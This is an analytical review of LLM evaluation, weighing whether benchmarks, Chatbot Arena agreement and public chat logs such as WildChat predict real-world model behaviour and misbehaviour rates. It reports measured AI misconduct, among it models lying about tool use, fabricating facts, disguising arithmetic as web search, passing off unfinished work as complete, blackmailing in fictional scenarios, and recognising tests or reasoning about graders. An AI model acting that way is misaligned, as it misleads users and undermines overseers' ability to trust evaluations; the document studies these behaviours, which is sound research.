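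There are few public logs of real use outside programming. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey from November, lists datasets that mostly come from studies of failures or from software engineering. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) released more than 200,000 queries and interaction logs from two tools that find scientific papers and answer questions about them. These logs come from real use of deployed tools, but the worst outcome is usually a bad summary. There appears to be no comparable public log of agents that send people's emails, spend their money or use a web browser on their behalf, where a mistake could be much harder to undo.

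Even a complete log of an agent's work is hard to turn into a benchmark. A chatbot benchmark can reuse a stored prompt, but an agent's next step depends on what its last tool call returned. If the original agent opened one file and a new model opens another, the log has no record of what the new model would have seen. An evaluator has to rebuild the project as it was when the log was recorded, with the same software and permissions, or have another model simulate the tools' outputs. This may partly explain why predictions of agents' failures tend to have larger errors than predictions for chat.

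### What the assistant knows about the user

Most benchmarks ask each question in a new conversation, without giving the model any information about the user. But many assistants now store facts about their users or draw on their past activity. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, argue that tests without this information measure model behavior inaccurately.

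The researchers recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, divided equally among Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants. Two were medical questions from MMLU, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark about moral judgments. The researchers also put the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through a programming interface with no user history.

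Models gave much more varied answers in participants' own accounts than in tests without history. When asked to recommend companies, the models without history named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in participants' accounts. On one MMLU question, participants received all four possible answers, including some that never appeared in the tests without history.

This shows convincingly that results from testing through the programming interface can differ from what users see, but it doesn't show that personal history causes the whole difference. Consumer apps also add their own instructions and settings, and the experiment had no comparison group using the same apps without a history. Varied answers also aren't always a failure, since people with different tastes should get different film recommendations. The wrong answers to medical questions are more worrying,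 but the researchers deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently.

Wang and colleagues also simulated users to see how a whole benchmark might be affected. They gave the models 514 MMLU questions, adding either someone's past conversation from WildChat or a short description of a person. Scores varied more across ten simulated users than across ten repeated tests without history. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower with every simulated user than in any of the ordinary tests. With conversation histories, GPT-4o mini gave at least one new answer, compared with ten ordinary attempts, on 23% of the questions, and Gemini did so on 25%.

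The spread was comparable to the 3.7 points between the first and fifth models on a public MMLU leaderboard, where only 0.6 points separated the top two. Wang and colleagues conclude that personalisation could completely reorder the rankings. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they tested only two models, and the order won't change if a history lowers every model's score by about the same amount. The simulation may also exaggerate the effect, since a stranger's conversation about something else could distract the model.

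They suggest that a chatbot might pass a safety test for children and then become less accurate or less safe after months of conversation with one child. The safety part of this argument is plausible but untested, because none of their 13 prompts asked for anything harmful. A benchmark that starts a new conversation for each question couldn't detect such a change, and neither could one like WildBench that grades a single reply to a stored conversation.

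Wang and colleagues recommend adding simulated users to benchmarks and want developers to give researchers anonymised user profiles or realistic synthetic ones. Histories from WildChat are a convenient substitute, but the test would then reflect that site's unusual users. The full ChatGPT histories that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people to export would be a better starting point, because they record what one person asked over months or years. They still wouldn't include everything an app had inferred about that person, which only the developer can see.

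## Does agreement with a human-preference leaderboard show that a benchmark is representative?

Outsiders rarely see what people ask a deployed assistant, so benchmark makers usually check their benchmarks against Chatbot Arena instead. They reason that Arena visitors ask whatever they like and vote for the answer they prefer, so a benchmark that ranks models as the Arena does must reflect real use. Ni and colleagues call the Arena one of the field's gold standards, but say it isn't the only indicator of what people prefer.

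The usual evidence is a correlation between benchmark scores and Arena ratings. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman's looks only at the rankings, and for n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and are near 0 when the two measures are unrelated. The best-known figures date from spring 2024:

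| | Correlation | Models | Arena ratings from |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval | 0.93 (Spearman) | About 34 | 1 May 2024 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.96 (Spearman) | About 34 | 1 May 2024 |
| WildBench, comparing pairs of answers | 0.98 (Pearson) | 6 | 20 May 2024 |
| WildBench, grading single answers | 0.95 (Pearson) | 6 | 20 May 2024 |
| Arena-Hard, in the WildBench paper | 0.91 (Pearson) | 6 | 20 May 2024 |

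The MixEval models range from MPT-7B-Chat, an open model that was weak even at the time, to GPT-4o. For WildBench, Lin and colleagues had scores on every benchmark for 14 models, but their headline figures use only the top six, because future models will have to compete with the best. They also used the Arena's ratings for difficult English prompts instead of its overall ratings.

That is a sensible reason to focus on the top models, but six is very few. The paper's scores reproduce the 0.95 and 0.91 if the six are GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large and the small Llama-3-8B. Arena-Hard ranks these in the same order as the Arena, except that it swaps Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. Across all 14 models, Arena-Hard has a higher rank correlation (0.965) than WildBench's single-answer grades (0.943), though WildBench's paired comparisons still have the highest.

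Other papers report different figures for Arena-Hard's agreement with the Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), by Arena-Hard's developers, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.949 for 20 models, or 0.986 after adjusting for the style of answers. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports 0.857 for nine models. Which benchmark agrees better can also depend on the coefficient. The short benchmark in *Project MPG* (2024) agrees with the Arena better than MMLU does by Pearson's correlation on raw scores (0.92 against 0.77), but worse by rank correlation (0.69 against 0.85).

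### Mixing strong and weak models

A correlation can be high simply because the models differ greatly in ability. Here are ten invented models:

| Model | Leaderboard rating | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1300 | 86 |
| B | 1290 | 84 |
| C | 1280 | 87 |
| D | 1270 | 85 |
| E | 1200 | 78 |
| F | 1150 | 72 |
| G | 1100 | 65 |
| H | 1050 | 58 |
| I | 1000 | 50 |
| J | 950 | 41 |

Across all ten models, the benchmark's Pearson correlation with the leaderboard is 0.99 and its Spearman correlation is 0.94. Among the four best models, both correlations are exactly 0, so the benchmark doesn't help in choosing between them. If it had ranked those four in reverse order, the Spearman correlation for all ten would still have been 0.88, because it ranks the six weaker models correctly, as almost any reasonable test would.

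MixEval's published results also show weaker agreement with Arena among the top models. For the five with the highest Arena ratings (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Yi-Large), the rank correlation is −0.1 for MixEval and 0.6 for MixEval-Hard. Five models are too few to show that MixEval fails at the top, and three of them were within ten Arena points of one another. But someone choosing among those five can't rely on the overall correlation of 0.93 either.

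Small groups of models can also produce strong correlations by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks that test the safety of AI agents. With seven models, scores on two of the benchmarks were negatively correlated (−0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew seven of the 18 at random, about a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

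Researchers still make such comparisons with very few models, though some draw more careful conclusions. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026), which tests conversations in European languages, reports a Kendall's τ of 0.60 with the Arena for five models and calls it descriptive rather than significant. The two rankings agree on eight of the ten pairs of models, and a random ordering would do at least as well about 12% of the time.

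Tests of quite different skills can also rank models similarly. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall's τ of 0.80 between IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, and EQ-Bench, which tests its understanding of emotions. This agreement does not show that IFEval represents conversations about emotions.

Arena-Hard is mostly code, MixEval consists largely of trivia and exam questions, and WildBench roughly follows WildChat's mix of tasks. These can't all be the right mix for the same target population, yet all three benchmarks correlate with the Arena at about 0.9 or above. Ni and colleagues found that MixEval-Hard, which is almost entirely in English, agreed slightly better with the Arena's overall ratings than the Arena's own English ratings did. So even a correlation this high is weak evidence about whose questions a benchmark contains.

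### Evidence that the mix of topics matters

Some evidence does support treating agreement with the Arena as a sign that a benchmark is representative, because agreement seems to depend on what the benchmark covers. When Ni and colleagues compared existing benchmarks with the Arena, 10 of the 13 general ones had a correlation above 0.5, but only 1 of the 8 specialised ones did. MBPP, a programming test, reached only 0.28.

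But GSM8K, the only specialised benchmark above 0.5, agreed with the Arena much better than BoolQ, a general one. The scores also came from several public leaderboards, so different benchmarks cover different sets of models, sometimes fewer than 15. This uneven coverage could explain some of the contrast between general and specialised tests.

A more convincing comparison keeps the source benchmarks fixed. Ni and colleagues built another mixture with the same share of questions from each source as MixEval, but drew the questions at random instead of matching them to web queries. Its correlation with the Arena was clearly lower than MixEval's, and barely higher than that of a mixture with equal shares from every source. Matching also improved agreement with the Arena for each of the ten largest sources separately, by more than 40% for BoolQ and three others.

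So the choice of questions affects agreement with the Arena, which gives some support to the idea behind MixEval. But better topic coverage may not be the reason. The team points out that the matched part of a single benchmark agrees better with the Arena than the whole benchmark does, even though it covers fewer topics, and suggests that difficulty may play a part. Low agreement across a wide range of models is still a useful warning about a benchmark that claims to measure general helpfulness, even though benchmarks with very different mixes of requests can all show high agreement.

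### The Arena as a standard

Even perfect agreement would only show that a benchmark predicts the votes of the Arena's users, who are disproportionately developers and people testing models. The Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes many long documents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. In about 197,000 single-message conversations from the Arena, they found that, on average, 20% of each month's prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates.

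The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Because the Arena stops showing many older models to voters, their ratings continue to reflect the earlier prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from voting without an announcement. Comparing a benchmark with the whole leaderboard therefore means comparing it with votes on several different mixes of prompts.

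The main criticism in *The Leaderboard Illusion* concerns private testing. Developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model in the Arena, look at the results and publish only the best. Meta had 27 such versions there shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the Arena, and they say this experience prompted the study.

LMArena, which operates the Arena and has its own stake in the dispute, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says any developer may test unreleased models, subject to capacity, and that it published this policy in March 2024.

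The two sides also disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the better result benefits from the noise. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that error, the higher rating of two identical entries would be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 22.

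The paper's simulations suggest larger but inconsistent gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena rightly objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

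New votes would remove an advantage that came from luck, but not one that came from choosing the version Arena voters like best. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, which received ratings of 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena thinks it is good if testing helps developers find their best model. But testing on the Arena can only find the best model for Arena voters, who according to Willison tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A developer who selects for those tastes can honestly earn a higher rating, but this makes the rating a worse guide to how well the model will serve everyone else.

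A training experiment illustrates the risk for benchmarks. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, with different shares of it from the Arena, and compared their answers with Llama-3.1-8B's on Arena-Hard:

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

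The paper reports that training on prompts similar to Arena-Hard's raised the win rate on that benchmark by 112%. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes, so the result isn't evidence about the Arena itself. The objection is fair, but it makes the result more relevant to benchmarks validated against the Arena, because the gain occurred even though Arena-Hard correlates highly with human votes. MMLU scores stayed flat, but this doesn't prove that the model got no better at conversation, which MMLU doesn't measure. A test on requests from WildChat or another unrelated source would have been more informative.

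Access to Arena data is uneven. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. They and LMArena also disagree over the share of open models, mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena objects to the paper's figure of 8.8% and gives 40.9%, but the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's separate figure for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%.

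LMArena promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the rating "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in after release. These changes should reduce the advantage from lucky results, but they don't change the Arena's selection of users and prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with the finding about 27 private versions still in its abstract.

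### Safety scores and general capability

Votes are an even weaker standard for safety. A voter may prefer a confident false answer because it sounds better, and someone who wants help with a crime may vote against the model that refuses. In a 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues found that Arena ratings track general capability, and asked whether benchmarks designed to measure safety do too. They used *safetywashing* to mean presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

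They used the same capability score as for the Arena, which is the single weighted combination of 12 tests that captured the most variation between models. These are its Spearman correlations with four safety benchmarks, with higher scores always meaning safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
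| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |

A model could therefore improve on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by becoming more capable. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave may not. They advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of relying on this distinction.

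The sycophancy result is a problem for anyone who uses the Arena to validate a safety benchmark. Let a be the correlation between capability and Arena rating (0.621), and b the correlation between capability and resistance to sycophancy (−0.668). If both came from the same models, the correlation between Arena rating and resistance to sycophancy could be at most

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≈ 0.17

and it could be strongly negative. A good sycophancy test would then have disagreed with the Arena.

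Those models are now obsolete, and later studies have found more mixed results. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 newer models in 904 scenarios, many with several turns, covering honesty, manipulation, resistance to oversight and other behaviour. Models that did well on one kind of behaviour usually did well on the others. Among the 19 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks, overall alignment correlated with capability at 0.72.

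A correlation of 0.72 means that differences in capability statistically account for about half of the variation in alignment scores (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Capability may not be the cause, since the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. The remaining variation is substantial. For example, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 4.00 out of 5, below the older Claude 4 Sonnet's 4.33. Petrova and Burden also cite a finding of no correlation between honesty and capability on MASK, a test that separates honesty from accuracy.

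The study of agent-safety benchmarks found no consistent relationship either. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour across 21 models). With 40 models, the second correlation was −0.16, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the relationship really changed.

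The safety benchmarks also disagreed with each other. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, Llama-3.1-8B looked safest on AgentHarm, which asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. On R-Judge, which asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may have scored well because it tried the tasks and failed. A developer would have to read the transcripts to know whether it would refuse such tasks.

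## Do results on public chat data predict how models behave in deployment?

Benchmark makers compare their rankings with Chatbot Arena's because they can't see production traffic. OpenAI can see its own traffic. In 2026 its researchers used ChatGPT conversations to check whether a safety test could predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They then repeated the test with WildChat, a public chat log, in place of the private conversations. This is probably the most direct check of a public chat log so far. It covers safety, so it doesn't show whether WildChat can be used to rank models by helpfulness.

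### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. Suppose OpenAI is about to release GPT-5.4 and has recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2. The researchers pick user messages at random from those conversations and delete everything after each one. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply. If someone had spent four messages describing chest pain and then asked whether seeing a doctor could wait until Monday, GPT-5.4 would receive the whole exchange up to that question, including GPT-5.2's replies, and answer it.

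An LLM judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers use the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. Once GPT-5.4 is released, the same judge grades its real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

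The forecast takes the error formula's p(x) from the old model's traffic and its f(x) from the new model's replies. The forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model for different things, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product. To separate these causes, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own later conversations. Those messages have the right mix of requests, so any remaining error comes from the simulation.

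The team measures error as the larger rate divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2, written 2x. This measure doesn't capture the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half the cases in both sets of replies, both rates are half of what they should be, but they still match.

OpenAI's data don't cover all of ChatGPT's traffic either. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, employees, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. People with sensitive questions may be more likely to open a temporary chat or opt out, so the deployment rates probably have some selection bias too.

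### Forecasts from private conversations

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which problems are about to get worse. Williams and colleagues checked this for nine kinds of disallowed content across three successive releases, for a total of 27 comparisons. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are deliberately hard.

| Change in the real rate | Simulation had the right direction | Challenging Prompts had the right direction |
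|---|---|---|
| 1.5x or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5x | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The simulation did better only on the larger changes, which matter more. Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the scores couldn't indicate a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Counting them as misses is still fair, because the real rate of extremist content did change and the prompts didn't detect it. But the gap between 92% and 54% depends heavily on one kind of content that is very rare in production.

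Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of 1.5x across releases. With an error of that size, the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7.

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that each problem will stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better on average (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues point out that it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least 1.5x. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and selecting these categories favors the simulation, because an assumption of no change is always wrong by at least 1.5x in them.

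The individual forecasts vary a great deal in quality. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
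| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation's forecast came within 5% of the new rate.

*Calculator hacking* means using the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it were a search. The forecast for this behavior was 21x too low, whereas reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been only 3.2x too low. The researchers attribute most of the error to the simulation rather than to a change in what people asked. They suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. They calculate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5x.

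The GPT-5.2 conversations were six to fifteen weeks older than the GPT-5.4 ones, and the change in the mix of requests over that time caused only modest errors. If this holds for later releases, slightly old requests should remain useful. However, in the typical category, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI also updates the instructions it gives its models.

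The team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release, which few benchmark makers do, but these original forecasts did not significantly beat either the Challenging Prompts or the assumption of no change. The team improved the simulation after the release but before looking at the results, and the revised forecasts clearly beat the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers found and corrected two errors in the figures for the alternatives, both of which had favoured their own method. The final comparison with the Challenging Prompts gives p = 0.047, which the researchers say shouldn't count as confirmation.

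Agents are harder to simulate because their replies may depend on what a tool returns. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. That model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past examples of tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. When GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model simulating the tools lacked those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

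This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic, at least to GPT-5.4, which also simulated the tools. When GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones. But Williams and colleagues don't report whether their forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, were accurate.

### Replacing private conversations with WildChat

Academic researchers and governments can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so the method is useful to them only if it works with public data. OpenAI published two analyses of whether it does, which cover different models and report different measures.

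For each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random WildChat conversations and replaced the last reply with a new one from the model. The misbehaviour rates they estimated this way differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come out as about 24 or 4. The average error was 1.75x when the conversations came from recent ChatGPT traffic. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would have the lower rate of some misbehaviour were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

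An average error of 2.44x may seem surprisingly small for conversations that people had two or three years earlier, on a website that attracted unusual users. The error formula suggests why. Suppose that every type of request has a share of the log within a factor k of its share in production:

p(x)/k ≤ q(x) ≤ k p(x)

Suppose each type of request has the same failure rate in the chat log as in deployment. If no type's share of requests differs between the two by more than a factor of k, the overall failure rate can't differ by more than a factor of k either, because it is the sum of each type's share times its failure rate. The shares of self-expression and practical guidance, for example, differed by a factor of about two between the Australian WildChat conversations and ChatGPT's worldwide figures. Differences of that size can produce errors of about 2x but not 20x. The bound fails when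 the log lacks a type of request that occurs in deployment, because no finite k covers that difference.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added GPT-5 and an older model, o3. Their post covers five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They call the predictions "surprisingly accurate" and report that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of about 11. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, such an estimate could be from 0.9 to 110 per 100,000.

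The rates in the post span four orders of magnitude, so that level of accuracy is enough to separate failures that happen once in 300 replies from those that happen once in 100,000, but not to show that a new model encourages emotional reliance twice as often as the old one.

The correlation between the WildChat and production rates was 0.65. Part of that correlation arises because some failures are far more common than others, just as mixing strong and weak models raises a benchmark's correlation with the Arena. Fabricated facts will probably outnumber extremist content in almost any collection of conversations. A better test is whether, for each kind of misbehaviour, the WildChat rates put the five models in the same order as the production rates. The rank correlation averaged 0.57 across 18 kinds, slightly worse than if the first and third models were swapped and the rest were ranked correctly.

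Old prompts can also expose failures that first appear in newer models. GPT-5.1 was the first model to show calculator hacking, and it did so at similar rates in production and on WildChat conversations, which predate the model.

WildChat did worst on the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting unfinished work as complete. Sheahan and Carroll say errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. That is hard to reconcile with the post's average error of 3.6x for all the misalignment categories, most of which are the agent-related ones. A multiplicative error is never below 1, so errors 37 times larger than the others would average at least 37x. The most likely explanation is that a few very large errors dominate the first figure, while the second comes from a kind of average that gives them less weight.

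WildChat is a poor guide to how models use tools, because its conversations contain almost no tool use. The real rates in this comparison also came from ChatGPT, where most use is still conversation. Nobody has compared a public log with production traffic from a dedicated agent such as Codex, and few public logs of agents cover work other than programming.

Outsiders also usually can't see the reasoning a model produces before answering, which OpenAI's judge could read. Some kinds of dishonesty are hard to detect without it. For example, a judge that sees only the answer may not be able to tell whether the model was hiding doubts or had none. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld the reasoning, the average error rose only from 3.6x to 4.0x for misalignment but roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. In the paper's analysis of three models, the average error rose from 2.5x to 3.1x, a difference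 that was not statistically significant.

OpenAI validated WildChat only for its own models and also supplied the judge. WildChat's original replies came from OpenAI's models too, so a new GPT model continues a conversation that a user had with an older one. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether the data would work as well for other companies' models. Anthropic or Google could settle this by repeating the comparison with their own traffic.

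The validation also applies to a large random sample of WildChat, including the greetings and fragments. WildBench comes from the same log, but Lin and colleagues removed the easy, toxic and long conversations, and their judge scores helpfulness. The validation of WildChat therefore doesn't show that WildBench results estimate misbehaviour in production.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll tested other companies' models on WildChat, but had no production rates to compare with. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of what to look for.

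Sheahan and Carroll compared the resulting ranking with one from the automated audit Petri. The Petri scores came from a chart published in January 2026 by Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the company that developed Petri. Some points on the chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll used release dates to infer which models these were.

The rank correlation was 0.973 for the 11 models in both rankings. Only 2 of the 55 pairs were in a different order, because one model moved past two neighbours while the others kept their order. The rankings agree closely even though the tests are very different. Petri's scenarios are synthetic, have several turns, and give models opportunities for serious misconduct such as deception or escaping oversight. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

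Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect everyday faults, such as making things up or complying too readily, in which case the agreement is weak evidence about serious misconduct.

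The explanation based on everyday faults seems more likely, because a short chat about a cover letter gives a model no chance to subvert oversight. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's separate scores for each kind of misconduct would help test this. If WildChat predicted the scores for subverting oversight as well as it predicts the total, the case for a general tendency would be much stronger.

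Release dates could also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores show a similar trend over time, and if newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will agree even if the tests measure different things. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would reduce this problem, but 11 models are too few to split by release date.

The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, which follow policies similar to its own. Sheahan and Carroll raise this concern themselves. They repeated the grading with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, with 5 of 105 pairs reversed. But o3 is another OpenAI model, so it could share the bias. A judge from Anthropic or Google would have been a more useful check.

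### How many conversations it takes

Even a perfectly representative sample can miss a failure completely if it is too small. If a failure occurs in a share r of replies, the chance that n independent replies contain no case of it is

(1 − r)ⁿ

Setting the chance of seeing no cases of a failure to 5% and solving for its rate r gives approximately r = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A sample of n items therefore has at least a 95% chance of including a given failure if its rate is 3/n or higher.

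| Sample | Items | Lowest rate with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| AlignBench | 683 | 0.44% |
| WildBench | 1,024 | 0.29% |
| WildChat replies in the Petri comparison | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| WildChat replies for each model in the validation | 100,000 | 0.003% |

Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, only fabricating facts, at 0.32%, reached WildBench's threshold in GPT-5.4's real use, and none reached AlignBench's. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 of every 100,000 replies, so a random sample of 1,024 replies would have about a 5% chance of including at least one case.

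The thresholds for WildBench and AlignBench are also too low, since they assume random samples of real use. Both benchmarks exclude sensitive requests, so some failures have little or no chance of appearing however many items there are. The rule also assumes that conversations are independent, and repeated users weaken that assumption. If 100,000 WildChat conversations carried only as much information as 10,000 independent ones, the threshold would rise from 0.003% to 0.03%. The reduction was far larger than tenfold in Kireyev's sample of risky WildChat prompts.

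Estimating a rate takes many more conversations than finding one case. With k observed cases, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k times the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 cases. Collecting that many would take about 300,000 replies at GPT-5.4's rate for emotional reliance, and about 2.6 million for unsafe help with self-harm or suicide, which occurred in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies.

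Failures that nobody has thought to look for are even harder to notice. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues wanted to be confident of finding any new kind of misalignment in about 700,000 real conversations. They assumed their automated audit would need at least ten cases to recognise a new kind, and allowed for up to ten such kinds. This raised the lowest rate they could confidently detect to about 0.003%, nearly seven times what the 3/n rule gives for a sample of that size. There is little evidence that ten cases are enough. The only new failure they know of from the whole period, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, was so common in that model that the audit could hardly have missed it.

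Even a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The researchers suggest deliberately sampling riskier conversations and then reweighting the results, but this can't find failures that depend on abilities or tools absent from the old conversations. Developers still need stress tests to find those. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accordingly lists deployment simulation alongside fixed sets of tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

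### When a model recognises a test

More data won't help if a model behaves differently because it knows it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues used their method to compare GPT-5.2's production conversations with its transcripts from tests of scheming, cheating, coding and mathematics. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and decided whether it came from a test. The team also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for *metagaming*, any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

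| | Production | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy identifies a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Simulated conversations looked much more like production, with 5.1% identified as tests. This strongly supports starting from real requests. The separate copy relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to create a file called "solution.py". MixEval consists mostly of exam and trivia questions, so it would presumably be just as easy to recognise.

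How often chat logs look like tests is harder to predict. In production, the conversations wrongly identified as tests were mostly from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Many Chatbot Arena visitors and some WildChat users were also trying out models, so their real prompts may look like tests more than 5% of the time. Williams and colleagues measured recognition only for conversations that began as recent ChatGPT traffic, so their result doesn't show whether this is true of WildChat.

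Unexpected events can also prompt a model to suspect a test. In a discussion of the forum post by Williams and colleagues, one commenter said this happens when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since the model last read it. Both also happen in real work, so removing every sign of a test wouldn't stop a model from suspecting one.

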